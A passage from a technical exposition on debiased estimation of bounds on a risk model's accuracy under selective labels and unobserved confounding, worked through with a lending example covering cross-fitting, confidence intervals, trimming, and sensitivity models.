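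A plug-in estimate can be closer to the truth than a debiased one when its errors happen to cancel. If the lender uses the shares it counted in each stratum, the two methods give identical answers, because the corrections among funded applicants add up to zero. Debiasing matters when a model has to generalise across many traits.

Ulichney and Coston apply the same kind of correction when they estimate a model's error in a new place. In their experiments, the debiased estimate was also more accurate than standard plug-in estimates that corrected for both selection and the new mix of cases.

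### Fitting on some cases and evaluating on others

The correction works only if the prediction errors Y − μ̂1(x) are computed on cases that were not used to fit μ̂1. A flexible model may memorise its training cases, predicting nearly 1 for each funded defaulter and nearly 0 for each funded repayer. Its errors on those cases would be close to zero, and so would the correction, even if its predictions for unfunded applicants were badly wrong.

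Cross-fitting avoids this by never using a case to fit the functions that evaluate it:

1. Split the cases at random into folds, for example five folds of 200 applicants.
2. Set one fold aside. Fit π̂1 on all cases in the other folds, and fit μ̂1 on the selected cases in those folds.
3. For each case in the fold set aside, compute one corrected value with the lower multiple and one with the upper multiple.
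4. Turn these into contributions to the accuracy measure by multiplying by β1(x) and adding β0(x). The sign rule determines which multiple to use for the highest performance and which for the lowest.
5. Repeat until every fold has had its turn, then average each set of contributions over all cases.

Every case contributes to the average, so cross-fitting does not waste data as a single split would. The estimates depend slightly on the random split, and repeating the procedure with several splits shows how much.

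The model under evaluation must also be fixed beforehand. Rambachan and colleagues split the Australian bank's applications into two parts, built the credit score on the funded applications in one, and used the other to estimate the bounds. A lender that evaluated a score on its own training data would overestimate its accuracy, and debiasing would not correct the error.

The next table shows each loan applicant's contribution to the bounds on squared error, with multiples of one half and two. It uses the correct π1 and μ1 in each stratum.

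| Applicants | Number | Contribution to lowest squared error | Contribution to highest squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, funded, defaulted | 48 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| A, funded, repaid | 432 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| A, unfunded | 120 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| B, funded, defaulted | 48 | 0.70 | 1.33 |
| B, funded, repaid | 112 | 0.00 | −0.27 |
| B, unfunded | 240 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Average | | 0.119 | 0.176 |

The averages match the bounds from the earlier formulas. The lender can try another multiple without fitting new models, by reusing the same two quantities for each case and changing only Γ.

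### How accurate the estimates are

Rambachan and colleagues prove that the error of each estimated bound is at most of the order of

1/√n + (error in π̂1 × error in μ̂1),

where n is the number of cases and the error of a fitted function is its root-mean-square error over all cases. (With several folds, the products are added up.) The term 1/√n is ordinary sampling error, which would remain even if the lender knew both functions exactly.

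If the product of the errors in the two functions shrinks faster than 1/√n, it becomes negligible in large samples, and the estimated lower and upper bounds jointly follow a normal distribution centred on the true bounds. It is enough for both errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), because n^(−1/4) × n^(−1/4) = n^(−1/2). With 10,000 cases, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01, so each fitted function can be about ten times less precise than the final estimate. One function can also converge more slowly than n^(−1/4) if the other converges fast enough to keep the product shrinking faster than 1/√n.

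Many machine-learning methods can reach this rate when the true functions are fairly smooth or depend on only a few traits. The lender cannot directly check whether its own models reach it. The observed risk μ1 is usually the harder function to estimate, because the model learns it only from selected cases. Stratum B has 160 such applicants, of whom 48 defaulted.

The proof also requires that π1(x) and its estimate stay above a fixed positive number, that β1(x) is bounded, and that both fitted functions approach the true functions as the sample size grows. It does not require any particular machine-learning method.

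The sign rule adds no difficulty here, because the analyst does not have to estimate β1(x). Liu and colleagues have a harder problem, because the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness depend on the sign of a function they must estimate. So they also assume that few cases lie near the point where that sign changes.

### Confidence intervals for the bounds and for the true value

To calculate a bound's standard error, the analyst subtracts the average from each case's contribution, averages the squared deviations, divides by n, and takes the square root. In the lending example, the standard error is 0.0073 for the lower bound on squared error and 0.0126 for the upper bound. The upper bound is noisier because it gives more weight to the few funded applicants who represent the unfunded.

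Averaging the products of the two deviations gives the covariance between the estimates. Their correlation here is 0.94 because the same defaulters raise both bounds. Rambachan and colleagues prove that this estimate of the variances and covariance becomes exact as the sample grows.

The lender can now build several 95% confidence intervals, which answer different questions.

| What the interval should contain | 95% confidence interval |
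|---|---|
| The lower bound on squared error | 0.104 to 0.133 |
| The upper bound on squared error | 0.152 to 0.201 |
| The whole identified set, from one bound to the other | 0.104 to 0.201 |
| The model's true squared error | 0.107 to 0.197 |

The confidence interval for the whole identified set extends from 1.96 standard errors below the estimated lower bound to 1.96 standard errors above the estimated upper bound. It contains both true bounds in at least 95% of samples.

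The interval for the true squared error can be shorter. Charles Manski and Guido Imbens pointed out in 2004 that when the bounds are far apart, the true value cannot be close to both. If it is near the lower bound, only sampling error at that end can make the interval miss it. Each end therefore needs to extend only 1.645 standard errors beyond the estimated bound, which allows a 5% chance of error there instead of 2.5%.

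When the bounds are close together, the true value may be near both, and 1.645 is too small. Imbens and Manski proposed choosing the number of standard errors c to solve

Φ(c + width ÷ larger standard error) − Φ(−c) = 0.95,

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and the width is the distance between the estimated bounds. With multiples of one half and two, the width is 4.6 standard errors and c is 1.645. With multiples of 0.9 and 1.1, the width is only 0.8 standard errors and c is about 1.70. With no width at all, c is 1.96, as in an ordinary confidence interval.

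In 2009 Jörg Stoye showed that this method depends on an assumption Imbens and Manski had not made explicit, which is that the sampling error in the estimated width is close to zero when the true width is. Outcome-ratio limits meet this assumption if the bounds are narrow because the analyst chose multiples near 1, since the width and its sampling error are both proportional to the gap between the multiples. Stoye also gave an interval for cases where the assumption fails, and it uses the covariance.

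Rambachan and colleagues refer to confidence intervals for the identified set and cite both of these methods, although the methods are mainly designed to cover the true value. An analyst should say which kind of interval a figure shows. An interval for the true value is enough for a claim about how well the model performs. An interval for the whole set is safer if readers will use both ends, for example to say that the data allow errors as low as the lower end and as high as the upper end.

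With 100,000 applicants in the same proportions, the interval for the true squared error would be 0.118 to 0.178, almost the same as the bounds of 0.119 to 0.176. All the intervals assume that p0 is between half and twice μ1.

Precision and calibration need a small adjustment, because their β1(x) includes the share of cases flagged or in a score band. If the past applicants are a sample from a larger population, that share has sampling error too. For precision, the analyst can account for this by subtracting the estimated precision from each flagged case's corrected value, dividing by the share flagged, and counting unflagged cases as zero. The upper bound on precision, 0.48, then has a standard error of 0.058, compared with 0.061 if the share is treated as known.

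### Simulations

Rambachan and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data, where they knew the true bounds. Each case had 50 recorded traits, of which 20 affected selection and 25 affected the outcome. Unselected cases had the outcome 0.75 times as often as selected cases with the same traits. They trained a model on selected cases in one dataset, then estimated bounds on its performance in another, assuming this ratio was between 2/3 and 3/2. They ran 1,000 simulations for each sample size and recorded how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true bound.

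| Cases | Coverage, lower bound on squared error | Coverage, upper bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 93.9% | 93.4% |
| 2,500 | 93.9% | 94.2% |

The average error of the estimates was at most 0.001 in every setting, compared with a standard deviation of 0.011 at 500 cases. The lowest coverage was 93.4%. With 1,000 runs, coverage varies by about 0.7 percentage points by chance, so the intervals seem at most slightly too short. These figures are for each bound separately, and the study does not report how often an interval contained the model's true performance.

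The published results appear to contain two mistakes. A note under the results names the opposite bounds from those in the headings and the main text. At 2,500 cases, the average estimated standard error for squared error is given as 0.008, twice the actual standard deviation of 0.004. The 0.008 is probably a misprint, because intervals twice as long as necessary would cover the bound nearly every time, and the reported coverage is 93.9%.

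The simulated selection was also easy to handle. The selection formula implies that about 95% of cases had between a 27% and a 73% chance of being selected. Lenders, judges and doctors often have some kinds of cases that they almost never select, and these simulations do not show how the method performs in those settings.

### When few similar cases were selected

Suppose the lender had funded only 20 of the 400 applicants in stratum B, and 6 of them defaulted. The observed risk is still 0.30, but each funded applicant now represents 19 unfunded ones. With Γ = 2, the corrected value is 27.6 for a funded defaulter and −11.4 for a funded repayer. If one of the 14 repayers had defaulted instead, the estimated upper bound on the true risk in B would have risen by almost 0.10, rather than 0.01 as in the original example. The standard error for the stratum rises from 0.058 to 0.20.

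Signs of the problem in the output include estimated selection probabilities near zero, a few corrected values far larger than the rest, a standard error that jumps when the lender adds a small group, and estimates that change noticeably between random splits. In extreme cases, an estimated risk can be negative, or the estimated lower bound can exceed the upper one. Errors in the fitted functions also matter more, because the formula for the remaining error divides by π̂1(x).

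Rambachan and colleagues assume that selection probabilities stay away from zero and leave open what to do if they don't. Analysts commonly respond by trimming, a word that covers two different procedures:

- **Dropping cases** whose estimated selection probability is below a threshold, such as 0.10. The bounds then describe only the remaining cases, and the lender learns nothing about the applicants it has rarely funded.
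- **Raising small probabilities** to the threshold. This keeps everyone and reduces the noise, but it makes π̂1 wrong on purpose. If the true probability is 0.05, the threshold is 0.10 and μ̂1 is too high by 0.05, the remaining error is 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.05.

The lender can also keep everyone without extreme weights by dropping the outcome-ratio limit for groups with weak overlap and letting p0 be anywhere from 0 to 1. The bounds for those groups then no longer depend on π̂1 or μ̂1. In the stratum with 20 funded applicants, the range would be 0.015 to 0.965, which is very wide but accurately reflects how little we can learn about 400 people from 20 loans. The lender should report the threshold in any case, because the bounds depend on it.

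### Limits above 1, and other kinds of limit

The estimator uses Γ × μ1(x) as the upper limit on p0(x) even where this exceeds 1. In the group with an observed risk of 0.60 and 40% funded, Γ = 2 implies that 120% of unfunded applicants would default. The highest true risk comes out as 0.96, which looks possible, but capping p0 at 1 gives the correct figure of 0.84. The mistake becomes obvious only at higher observed risks. At 0.70, with the same share funded, the highest true risk would be 1.12.

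Ignoring the cap makes the bounds wider than necessary, but they remain valid. In the simulations, 3/2 times the observed risk exceeded 1 for about 8% of cases, so the bounds were probably slightly too wide. The analyst can check for this problem by counting the unselected cases for which Γ × μ̂1(x) is above 1.

The analyst can fix this by replacing the corrected value wherever Γ × μ̂1(x) exceeds 1, using the recorded outcome for selected cases and 1 for unselected cases. In the example, 96 funded applicants defaulted and 240 applicants were unfunded, so the average is (96 + 240)/400 = 0.84. An error in μ̂1 may lead the analyst to apply the cap to the wrong cases. This does little harm, because the capped and uncapped limits are nearly equal close to the switching point, and choosing the wrong one can only make the upper limit too high.

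The same method works for any limit of the form a + b × μ1(x). The analyst uses b in place of Γ and adds a to the corrected value of each unselected case. A cap of ten percentage points above the observed risk has a = 0.10 and b = 1. The upper limit 1 − (1 − μ1(x))/Λ from the full marginal sensitivity model has a = 1 − 1/Λ and b = 1/Λ. With Λ = 2, the highest true risk in the group with observed risk 0.60 is 0.72. The analyst again uses μ̂1 to decide which of the model's two upper limits applies.

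For limits based on a proxy outcome, the lender must also estimate γ1(x), the rate at which the proxy agrees with the true outcome among selected cases. Suppose the upper limit on p0(x) is 1 − γ1(x) + m0(x), as it is for credit-card defaults in stratum B. The corrected values are

- selected case: Y − (π0(x) ÷ π1(x)) × (agreement − γ1(x)), where agreement is 1 if the proxy matches the outcome and 0 if not
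- unselected case: 1 − γ1(x) + the proxy

The share m0(x) drops out because the lender sees the proxy for every unfunded applicant and can use it directly. In stratum B the corrected values average 0.36, the same as the highest true risk calculated earlier. The remaining error is again a product, this time of the error in π̂1 and the error in the estimated agreement rate.

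## Estimating bounds on true and false positive rates

Rambachan and colleagues estimate the bounds on the true positive rate by solving an optimisation problem on a sample. Their method can bound any average among people who have the outcome, or among people who don't, but it does not give a confidence interval. If the lender has fixed its threshold in advance, it can instead use a ratio of two averages and calculate an interval with the methods in the previous section.

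### Solving the problem on a sample

The method splits the cases at random into three folds:

1. On the first fold, the analyst fits π̂1 and μ̂1.
2. On the second fold, the analyst fits the constraint, meaning the limits on the missing risk. Under an outcome-ratio limit, this takes only another estimate of μ1(x), here called h(x). The analyst computes each case's corrected value for μ1 and regresses these values on the recorded traits.
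3. On the third fold, each case gets its corrected value for μ1, and each unselected case also gets an adjustment between (Γlow − 1)h(x) and (Γhigh − 1)h(x). A solver finds the adjustments that make the ratio highest or lowest.

The ratio for the true positive rate is the sum of corrected values and adjustments among flagged cases, divided by the same sum among all cases. The Charnes–Cooper transformation turns the problem of bounding this ratio into a linear program.

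With the correct functions, the lender's corrected values add up to 60 defaulters in stratum A and 120 in stratum B. To find the highest rate, the program adds 0.30 for each of the 240 unfunded applicants in B and subtracts 0.05 for each of the 120 in A. The totals become 54 in A and 192 in B, so the highest rate is 192/(192 + 54) = 0.780, as before.

Rambachan and colleagues use the cut-off form of the solution to show that the program does not fit noise, even though it has one free adjustment for every unselected case. The position between the limits never falls as the score rises, so the program is in effect searching only among rising functions, which adds an error of only about 1/√n.

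The constraint is a bigger problem. Rambachan and colleagues prove that the error of the estimated bound is at most of the order of

1/√n + (error in π̂1 × error in μ̂1) + (error in h).

The last term is not multiplied by anything, because the adjustments use h(x) without a correction. Suppose the second fold gives h = 0.35 in stratum B instead of 0.30, and everything else is right. The program then counts 204 flagged defaulters, and the upper bound is 0.791 instead of 0.780. If h is 0.325, which halves its error, the upper bound is 0.786, so the error in the bound also falls only by half. In the previous section, halving the errors in both fitted functions cut the debiased error by more than two thirds.

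Regressing corrected values helps because errors from the first fold then affect h mainly through a product of errors. The regression still has its own error, which usually shrinks more slowly than 1/√n when the method is flexible. Errors at different values of x may partly cancel, so the actual error can be smaller than the theorem's bound. But the theorem gives only a rate, not a normal approximation that could be used to build an interval. Rambachan and colleagues explain that the solution of such a program may not change smoothly with small changes in the population, so the usual influence-function argument requires further assumptions.

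If the fitted h(x) is negative for some case, that case's lower limit exceeds its upper limit and the program has no solution. A regression can easily produce negative values when defaults are rare, so Rambachan and colleagues trimmed h in their simulations.

Those simulations used the same design and multiples as the ones for overall performance. Random forests estimated the nuisance functions, and a lasso regression, which shrinks weak predictors to zero, estimated the constraint. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs.

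| Cases | Lower bound | Standard deviation | Bias | Upper bound | Standard deviation | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.504 | 0.015 | −0.003 | 0.545 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.504 | 0.010 | −0.004 | 0.544 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| 2,500 | 0.504 | 0.007 | −0.003 | 0.544 | 0.007 | 0.000 |

Rambachan and colleagues conclude that the bias quickly converges to zero. That fits the upper bound, but the bias of the lower bound hardly changes while the standard deviation halves. If it stayed at −0.003 with 10,000 cases, an ordinary 95% interval around the estimate would contain the true lower bound only about 86% of the time. The bias is small and in the safe direction, since it makes the estimated lower bound slightly too low. In a further test with 1,000 cases, the estimates stayed roughly centred on the true bounds as the upper multiple rose from 1 to 2.5 and the lower multiple fell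 to match.

### A ratio of two averages

When the model gives a yes-or-no flag, the earlier formula solves the program. The upper bound is F ÷ (F + M), where F is the average of f(x)μU(x) and M is the average of (1 − f(x))μL(x). F and M both have the form of an overall performance measure, so the analyst can debias each one separately and then compute the bound.

The delta method gives the standard error of a ratio. It replaces the ratio with its straight-line approximation near the estimate, so that each case has a single influence on the result. If a is a case's corrected value for F, b its corrected value for M, and R the estimated ratio, the influence is

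((1 − R) × a − R × b) ÷ (F + M).

The analyst then computes the standard error the same way as for overall performance. The table shows the calculation for the lender's upper bound, with multiples of one half and two.

| Applicants | Number | Value for F | Value for M | Influence on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, funded, defaulted | 48 | 0 | 1.11 | −3.53 |
| A, funded, repaid | 432 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
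| A, unfunded | 120 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
| B, funded, defaulted | 48 | 3.10 | 0 | 2.77 |
| B, funded, repaid | 112 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.80 |
| B, unfunded | 240 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Average | | 0.192 | 0.054 | 0 |

The upper bound on the model's true positive rate is 0.192 ÷ 0.246 = 0.780, with a standard error of 0.033. Reversing the multiples gives the lower bound of 0.538, with a standard error of 0.048. The bounds are far enough apart to use the one-sided critical value of 1.645, so the 95% interval for the true positive rate runs from 0.459 to 0.835.

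For the false positive rate, the analyst uses 1 minus each case's corrected value and swaps the limits. The standard errors are 0.026 for the lower bound and 0.017 for the upper bound. They are smaller than those for the true positive rate because the lender funded 544 borrowers who repaid and only 96 who defaulted.

This argument requires the same conditions as the estimates of overall performance, and F + M must not be close to zero. Errors in the fitted functions again enter only as products. With the wrong estimates used earlier for stratum B (a selection probability of 0.50 and an observed risk of 0.35), the plug-in upper bound on the true positive rate is 0.795 and the debiased ratio is 0.787.

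The formula also assumes a fixed threshold. A lender that flags the riskiest 40% of its sample is estimating the threshold too, which adds sampling error that the formula leaves out. Each interval applies to only one threshold, so a set of 95% intervals along an ROC curve will miss the true curve somewhere more than 5% of the time.

The approach extends to the generalized true positive rate, the average score among defaulters. Its upper bound is the value λ at which the terms (s(x) − λ) × corrected value average zero. The corrected value uses the upper multiple for cases scored above λ and the lower multiple for the others. A small error in estimating λ changes the multiple only for cases scored close to λ, whose terms are close to zero. The standard error is the standard deviation of the terms, divided by √n and by the average corrected value. For the newer model with three scores, the upper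 bound of 0.296 has a standard error of 0.013. The formula needs a small change if many cases have a score of exactly λ.

Bonvini and colleagues use HulC, a method that doesn't require calculating a variance. The analyst splits the data into six parts, computes the estimate in each, and reports the smallest and largest as a 95% interval. The interval misses the target when all six estimates fall on the same side of it. If each estimate is equally likely to fall above or below the target, this happens with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The lender would have about eight funded defaulters per stratum in each part, too few to fit a flexible model. HulC would not fix the linear-program estimate either, since an error in the constraint can push all six estimates in the same direction.

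### When the better of two limits changes with the traits

So far, each limit on p0(x) has been a smooth function of quantities the lender can estimate. Several of the limits from earlier sections are instead the larger or smaller of two or more such functions:

- With a proxy outcome, the lower limit is the larger of 1 − γ1(x) − m0(x) and γ1(x) + m0(x) − 1.
- With several loan officers, the lower limit on the true risk comes from whichever officer gives the highest one.
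- Under the full marginal sensitivity model, the upper limit is the smaller of Λμ1(x) and 1 − (1 − μ1(x))/Λ.

Each of these has a kink at the values of x where the two candidates are equal. An influence function depends on a slope, which is not defined at a kink.

Ignoring the kinks biases the bounds inward. Suppose two officers each handled 200 applicants in stratum B, and 20% of each officer's applicants were funded and defaulted in the long run. Each estimated share has a standard error of 0.028, so the larger of the two averages 0.216. If the lender used the larger estimate as the lower limit on the true risk, that limit would be 1.6 percentage points too high on average. Taking the smaller of two estimated upper limits likewise gives a result that is too low on average.

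Combining assumptions creates more kinks. Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen combine an instrument with the marginal sensitivity model, applying a selection limit within each value of the instrument. With Λ = 2 for each of the lender's original two officers, the lenient officer's cases put the true risk in B between 0.267 and 0.409, and the strict officer's cases put it between 0.11 and 0.38. The overlap, 0.267 to 0.38, takes its lower end from the lenient officer's cases and its upper end from the strict officer's.

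Rambachan and colleagues smooth the kinks. They replace the maximum of p values v1, …, vp with the log-sum-exponential function,

(1/α) × log(e^(αv1) + … + e^(αvp)),

where the analyst chooses α > 0. The result is at least as large as the maximum and exceeds it by at most log(p)/α. A version with −α in place of α approximates the minimum from below, with the same greatest error. Both have slopes everywhere, so the debiased estimators work again.

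The smoothed limits lie inside the true ones, so the smoothed range can exclude the true risk. With the original two officers and no selection limit, the true risk in B was between 0.22 and 0.52. Smoothing with α = 10 gives 0.233 to 0.518, and the error could have been as large as log(2)/10 = 0.069 if the officers had been tied. Moving each limit outward by log(p)/α restores validity and gives 0.16 to 0.59 here. With α = 100, the widened range is 0.213 to 0.527.

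A large α also has a drawback. It makes the function bend sharply near a tie, so the debiasing correction, which relies on a linear approximation, works less well. If each officer's estimated share is off by 0.03, the error left after debiasing can reach about 0.0045 with α = 10 and 0.032 with α = 100. An analyst should therefore try several values of α and report the one used.

The alternative is to choose the tighter limit for each case with functions fitted on other folds, then average the corrected values for that limit. Because the applicants who determine the choice are not in the average, the choice does not bias the estimate inward. Any officer's limits are valid, so a wrong choice only widens the bounds. Wrong choices occur only when the candidates differ by less than the error in the fitted functions. If that error is ε, they widen the bounds by at most about ε times the share of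 cases within ε of a tie.

A margin condition is an assumption that this share is small. If the share shrinks in proportion to ε, the resulting error is of order ε², like the products of errors in the earlier estimators, and the usual normal approximation holds. Rambachan et al. note that Levis et al. and Semenova take this approach, but leave it for future work in their own setting. The condition is plausible if officers differ clearly in leniency. It is doubtful in a court where a dozen judges behave almost alike, so the outward-adjusted smooth limits are easier to defend there.

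### Outcomes measured on a scale

A lender may care about the amount lost on a loan, not just whether the borrower defaulted. Under the marginal sensitivity model, each possible loss is between 1/Λ and Λ times as common among unselected cases as among selected cases with the same traits. The average loss among the unselected cases is highest when the largest losses are Λ times as common and the rest are 1/Λ times as common.

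Probabilities must still add up to one, and this fixes the dividing line. The share of losses that can be Λ times as common is 1/(1 + Λ), so the line is the quantile at τ = Λ/(1 + Λ). For Λ = 2, the largest third of losses doubles in frequency and the other two thirds halve. Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, write the highest average as

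(1/Λ) × (average outcome) + (1 − 1/Λ) × (average of the largest 1/(1 + Λ) of outcomes),

with every average taken among selected cases with traits x. The last average is known in finance as the conditional value at risk.

Suppose the lender's losses on funded borrowers in some group are whole thousands from $1,000 to $9,000, all equally common. The average loss is $5,000 and the average of the largest third is $8,000, so with Λ = 2 the average loss on unfunded applicants would be at most $6,500. The lowest possible average is $3,500. An outcome-ratio limit, which halves and doubles the average, would give a much wider range of $2,500 to $10,000.

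*Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* uses the same model but obtains wider bounds. It lets the weight on each selected case vary within the limits set by Λ, without requiring the weighted cases to match the population's recorded traits. With Λ = 2, a funded applicant in stratum B could stand for four people and a funded applicant in A for 1.125, which would make B 54% of all applicants instead of 40%. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* gives an example with one normally distributed trait in which the earlier bounds are √(σ² + 1) times as wide as the sharp ones, where σ is the trait's standard deviation.

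To exclude such weights, the weighted average of every function of the traits would have to match its population average, which would require infinitely many constraints. *Quantile Balancing* proves that one constraint is enough, namely that the weights reproduce the population average of the τ quantile of the outcome given x. The correct weights balance every function of the traits, so they satisfy this constraint even if the analyst estimates the quantile badly. A bad estimate therefore makes the interval too wide rather than too narrow. The method's guarantees assume a continuous outcome.

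### When the quantile is wrong

Dorn and colleagues turn the tail formula into a debiased estimator. It requires the selection probability, the quantile Q(x), and a regression for a transformed outcome. For the upper bound, the transformed outcome is Q(x) plus Λ times the difference if the outcome is above Q(x), and Q(x) minus 1/Λ times the difference if it is below. In the example, Q is $6,000, so a loss of $9,000 becomes $12,000 and a loss of $1,000 becomes $3,500. The nine transformed losses average $6,500, the same upper bound as before.

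If the analyst wrongly sets Q to $3,000, the transformed losses average $7,500. Any other wrong value would also give an average of at least $6,500, because the true quantile minimises the average. A mistake in the quantile therefore either makes the upper bound too high or leaves it unchanged. Dorn and colleagues prove the following, where "right" means the estimate converges to the correct function.

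| Quantile | Selection probability and regression for the transformed outcome | Estimated bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Right | At least one right | Sharp |
| Wrong | At least one right | Valid, but possibly too wide |
| Right or wrong | Both wrong | No guarantee |

They call the first property double sharpness and the second double validity. The regression counts as right if it learns the average of the transformed outcome computed with the estimated quantile, even when that quantile is wrong. For valid confidence intervals, the selection probability and the regression must both converge fast enough for the product of their errors to be negligible. The intervals then remain valid with a wrong quantile, even if the estimates are not normally distributed. This is useful because quantiles can be harder to estimate than averages.

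The protection is weak when Λ is close to 1. The transformed outcome is then almost the same as the original wherever the analyst puts Q, so a wrong quantile adds almost no extra width to absorb other errors. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026), which applies similar bounds to groups defined by how people would respond to a treatment, shows this in simulations with 2,000 cases. Wrong quantile models generally widened the bounds, but very little near Λ = 1, where finite-sample errors remained visible. The bootstrap intervals kept the fitted quantiles fixed, so the reported coverage leaves out the uncertainty from estimating them.

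*Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) extends the approach to the time until an event, when some people's follow-up ends before the event. A lender faces this when many of its loans are still being repaid. The bounds are sharp if the analyst correctly estimates both the quantile and the chance that follow-up ends early. If only the quantile is wrong, the bounds may be too wide, but they are still valid provided the regression for the transformed outcome is right.

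For a yes-or-no outcome, the quantile can only be 0 or 1, so the lender needs no quantile regression. The quantile is 1 when μ1(x) is above 1/(1 + Λ), the point where the full marginal sensitivity model switches between its two upper limits. Placing μ1(x) on the wrong side of this point amounts to using the wrong quantile, which can only widen the bounds. Dorn and colleagues show that the confidence intervals remain valid under the usual condition on the product of errors, without a margin condition.

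The same protection applies to the ratio for the true positive rate. With Λ = 2, the switch is at an observed risk of 1/3, and stratum B's observed risk is just below that, at 0.30. If the lender estimates B's risk as 0.35, it uses the wrong limit for B and the upper bound on the true positive rate rises from 0.780 to 0.791.

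## Bounding individual risk and deciding with it

The bounds so far describe how well a model performs over all applicants. A lender deciding on one application needs a range for the true risk of applicants like that one, from μL(x) to μU(x). If p0 is between half and twice μ1, this range is 0.09 to 0.12 in stratum A and 0.21 to 0.48 in stratum B. With dozens of recorded traits, the lender has to estimate both ends as functions of x. It then needs a rule for acting on a range instead of a single number.

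### Regressing the corrected values

Among applicants with the same traits, the corrected values built from influence functions average to the limit on the true risk. A regression estimates averages of this kind, so Rambachan and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Split the cases into two folds and fit π̂1 and μ̂1 on the first.
2. For each case in the second fold, compute one corrected value with the lower multiple and one with the upper multiple.
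3. Regress each set of corrected values on the recorded traits. The two fitted functions are the estimated lower and upper risk.

When the stratum is the only recorded trait, the regression returns the average corrected values in each stratum, which are 0.48 and 0.21 in B. The lender can also use fewer traits in step 3 than in step 1, for example if it cannot use some of them when it scores new applicants. The range then describes the average applicant with given values of the remaining traits.

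Estimating the risk at each x is harder than estimating an average. An average uses every case, and errors for different kinds of applicant partly cancel. The estimate at one x depends mainly on similar cases. The upper limit in stratum B has a standard error of 0.058 with 400 applicants. If the lender divided them into 20 groups of 20, the standard error in each group would be about 0.26, too large to be useful. A regression reduces the noise by pooling similar groups, but this adds error if the groups differ.

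The error therefore falls more slowly as the data grow. *B-Learner* (Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues, 2023) gives a rate of n^(−1/(2+r)) for a similar two-stage method, where r, between 0 and 2, measures the complexity of the functions that the second regression can fit. If r = 1, halving the error takes eight times as many cases, compared with four times as many for the sampling error of an average.

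### The comparison with an oracle

Rambachan and colleagues compare their estimator with an oracle, an imaginary analyst who knows the true π1(x) and μ1(x) and runs the same second regression. They prove that the estimator's root-mean-square error over all cases is at most the sum of

- the oracle's error,
- a remainder that depends on the product of the errors in π̂1 and μ̂1, averaged over similar cases by the second regression, and
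- a term that becomes negligible relative to the oracle's error.

The second regression must be stable, as linear regression, nearest-neighbour matching and random forests are. The estimated selection probabilities must also stay away from zero. Because the oracle's error shrinks slowly, the fitted functions can be less accurate here than when estimating overall performance. If the oracle's error is of order n^(−1/3), it is roughly enough for the errors in π̂1 and μ̂1 to shrink somewhat faster than n^(−1/6).

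The published remainder is proportional to Γ − 1, which seems to be a mistake because it would make the remainder zero at Γ = 1 and negative for the lower limit. The exact error for each x, worked out earlier for the average, is proportional to Γ, which gives the same rate.

The theorem's guarantee is relative to the oracle. If the lender fits a straight line to a curved risk, the oracle has the same error, and the theorem does not limit its size. The theorem also concerns the error averaged over all cases, so it gives no confidence interval for a particular applicant's range.

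In simulations, Rambachan and colleagues estimated the upper risk limit with a multiple of 3/2. They compared their method with the oracle and with a plug-in estimator that used neither corrected values nor sample splitting. With 5,000 cases and 500 traits, their method's mean squared error was 1.9% above the oracle's, compared with 18.4% for the plug-in. With 1,000 cases, the plug-in was competitive, but its error did not fall as the data grew.

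The design suited the method because selection and outcomes followed logistic formulas and the first-stage models were logistic regressions. The plug-in lacked both the correction and the splitting, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the gap.

### Ranges for an average and ranges for one person

Oprescu and colleagues assume the marginal sensitivity model and bound the average effect of a treatment on people with given traits, which is the difference between their average outcomes with and without it. For a yes-or-no outcome with μ1(x) below 1/(1 + Λ), their corrected value for the treated outcome reduces to the lender's formula with Γ = Λ. In their simulations, the method did about as well as its oracle with more than a few hundred cases.

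They also studied whether eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace pension, increases financial wealth. Earlier analyses of the same data often assumed no unobserved confounding and found a strong positive effect. With Λ at about 1.8, the lower bound on the effect was below zero for roughly half of the 9,915 people.

Other papers use related methods under different assumptions. *Bounds on the conditional and average treatment effect with unobserved confounding factors* (Yadlowsky, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) bounds treatment effects by minimising a loss function under Rosenbaum's model. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (2025) uses influence functions to bound effects on survival time when some patients' follow-up ends for reasons related to their prognosis.

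These ranges are all for averages. Even if the lender knew that 30% of applicants like this one default, it would not know whether this one will. Jin et al. and Yin et al. construct intervals for one person's outcome using conformal inference, which sets the width of a prediction interval from a model's past errors.

Suppose the lender wants an interval for the amount it would lose on a new loan. It fits a prediction model on some of its funded loans and records the size of the prediction errors on the others. It then finds the error size that 90% of those loans, suitably weighted, do not exceed, and extends the interval that far on each side of the new prediction. (The exact method also gives the new applicant a weight, which widens the interval slightly.)

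Without unobserved confounding, the weights are proportional to 1/π1(x), as in ordinary reweighting. Under the marginal sensitivity model with Λ = 2, each funded loan may count as 1.125 to 1.5 applicants in stratum A and 1.75 to 4 in stratum B. Within these limits, the method uses the weights that make the interval widest, which give the largest errors the most weight.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the prediction can only be "repays", "defaults" or "either". Suppose the lender predicts "repays" for everyone in A and "either" for everyone in B. At most 12% of A would default, so the prediction would be right for at least 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 = 92.8% of applicants. That meets a 90% target overall, although the prediction could be right for as few as 88% of applicants in A. Conformal guarantees of this kind hold on average over all applicants, not within each stratum.

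Jin and colleagues offer two guarantees. The first also averages over the datasets the lender might have drawn, while the second holds, with a chosen level of confidence, for the dataset the lender has. Both weaken if the lender has to estimate the selection probabilities.

| Range | What it should contain | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Regression of corrected values (Rambachan and colleagues) | The outcome rate among all cases with the same traits | Average error close to the oracle's |
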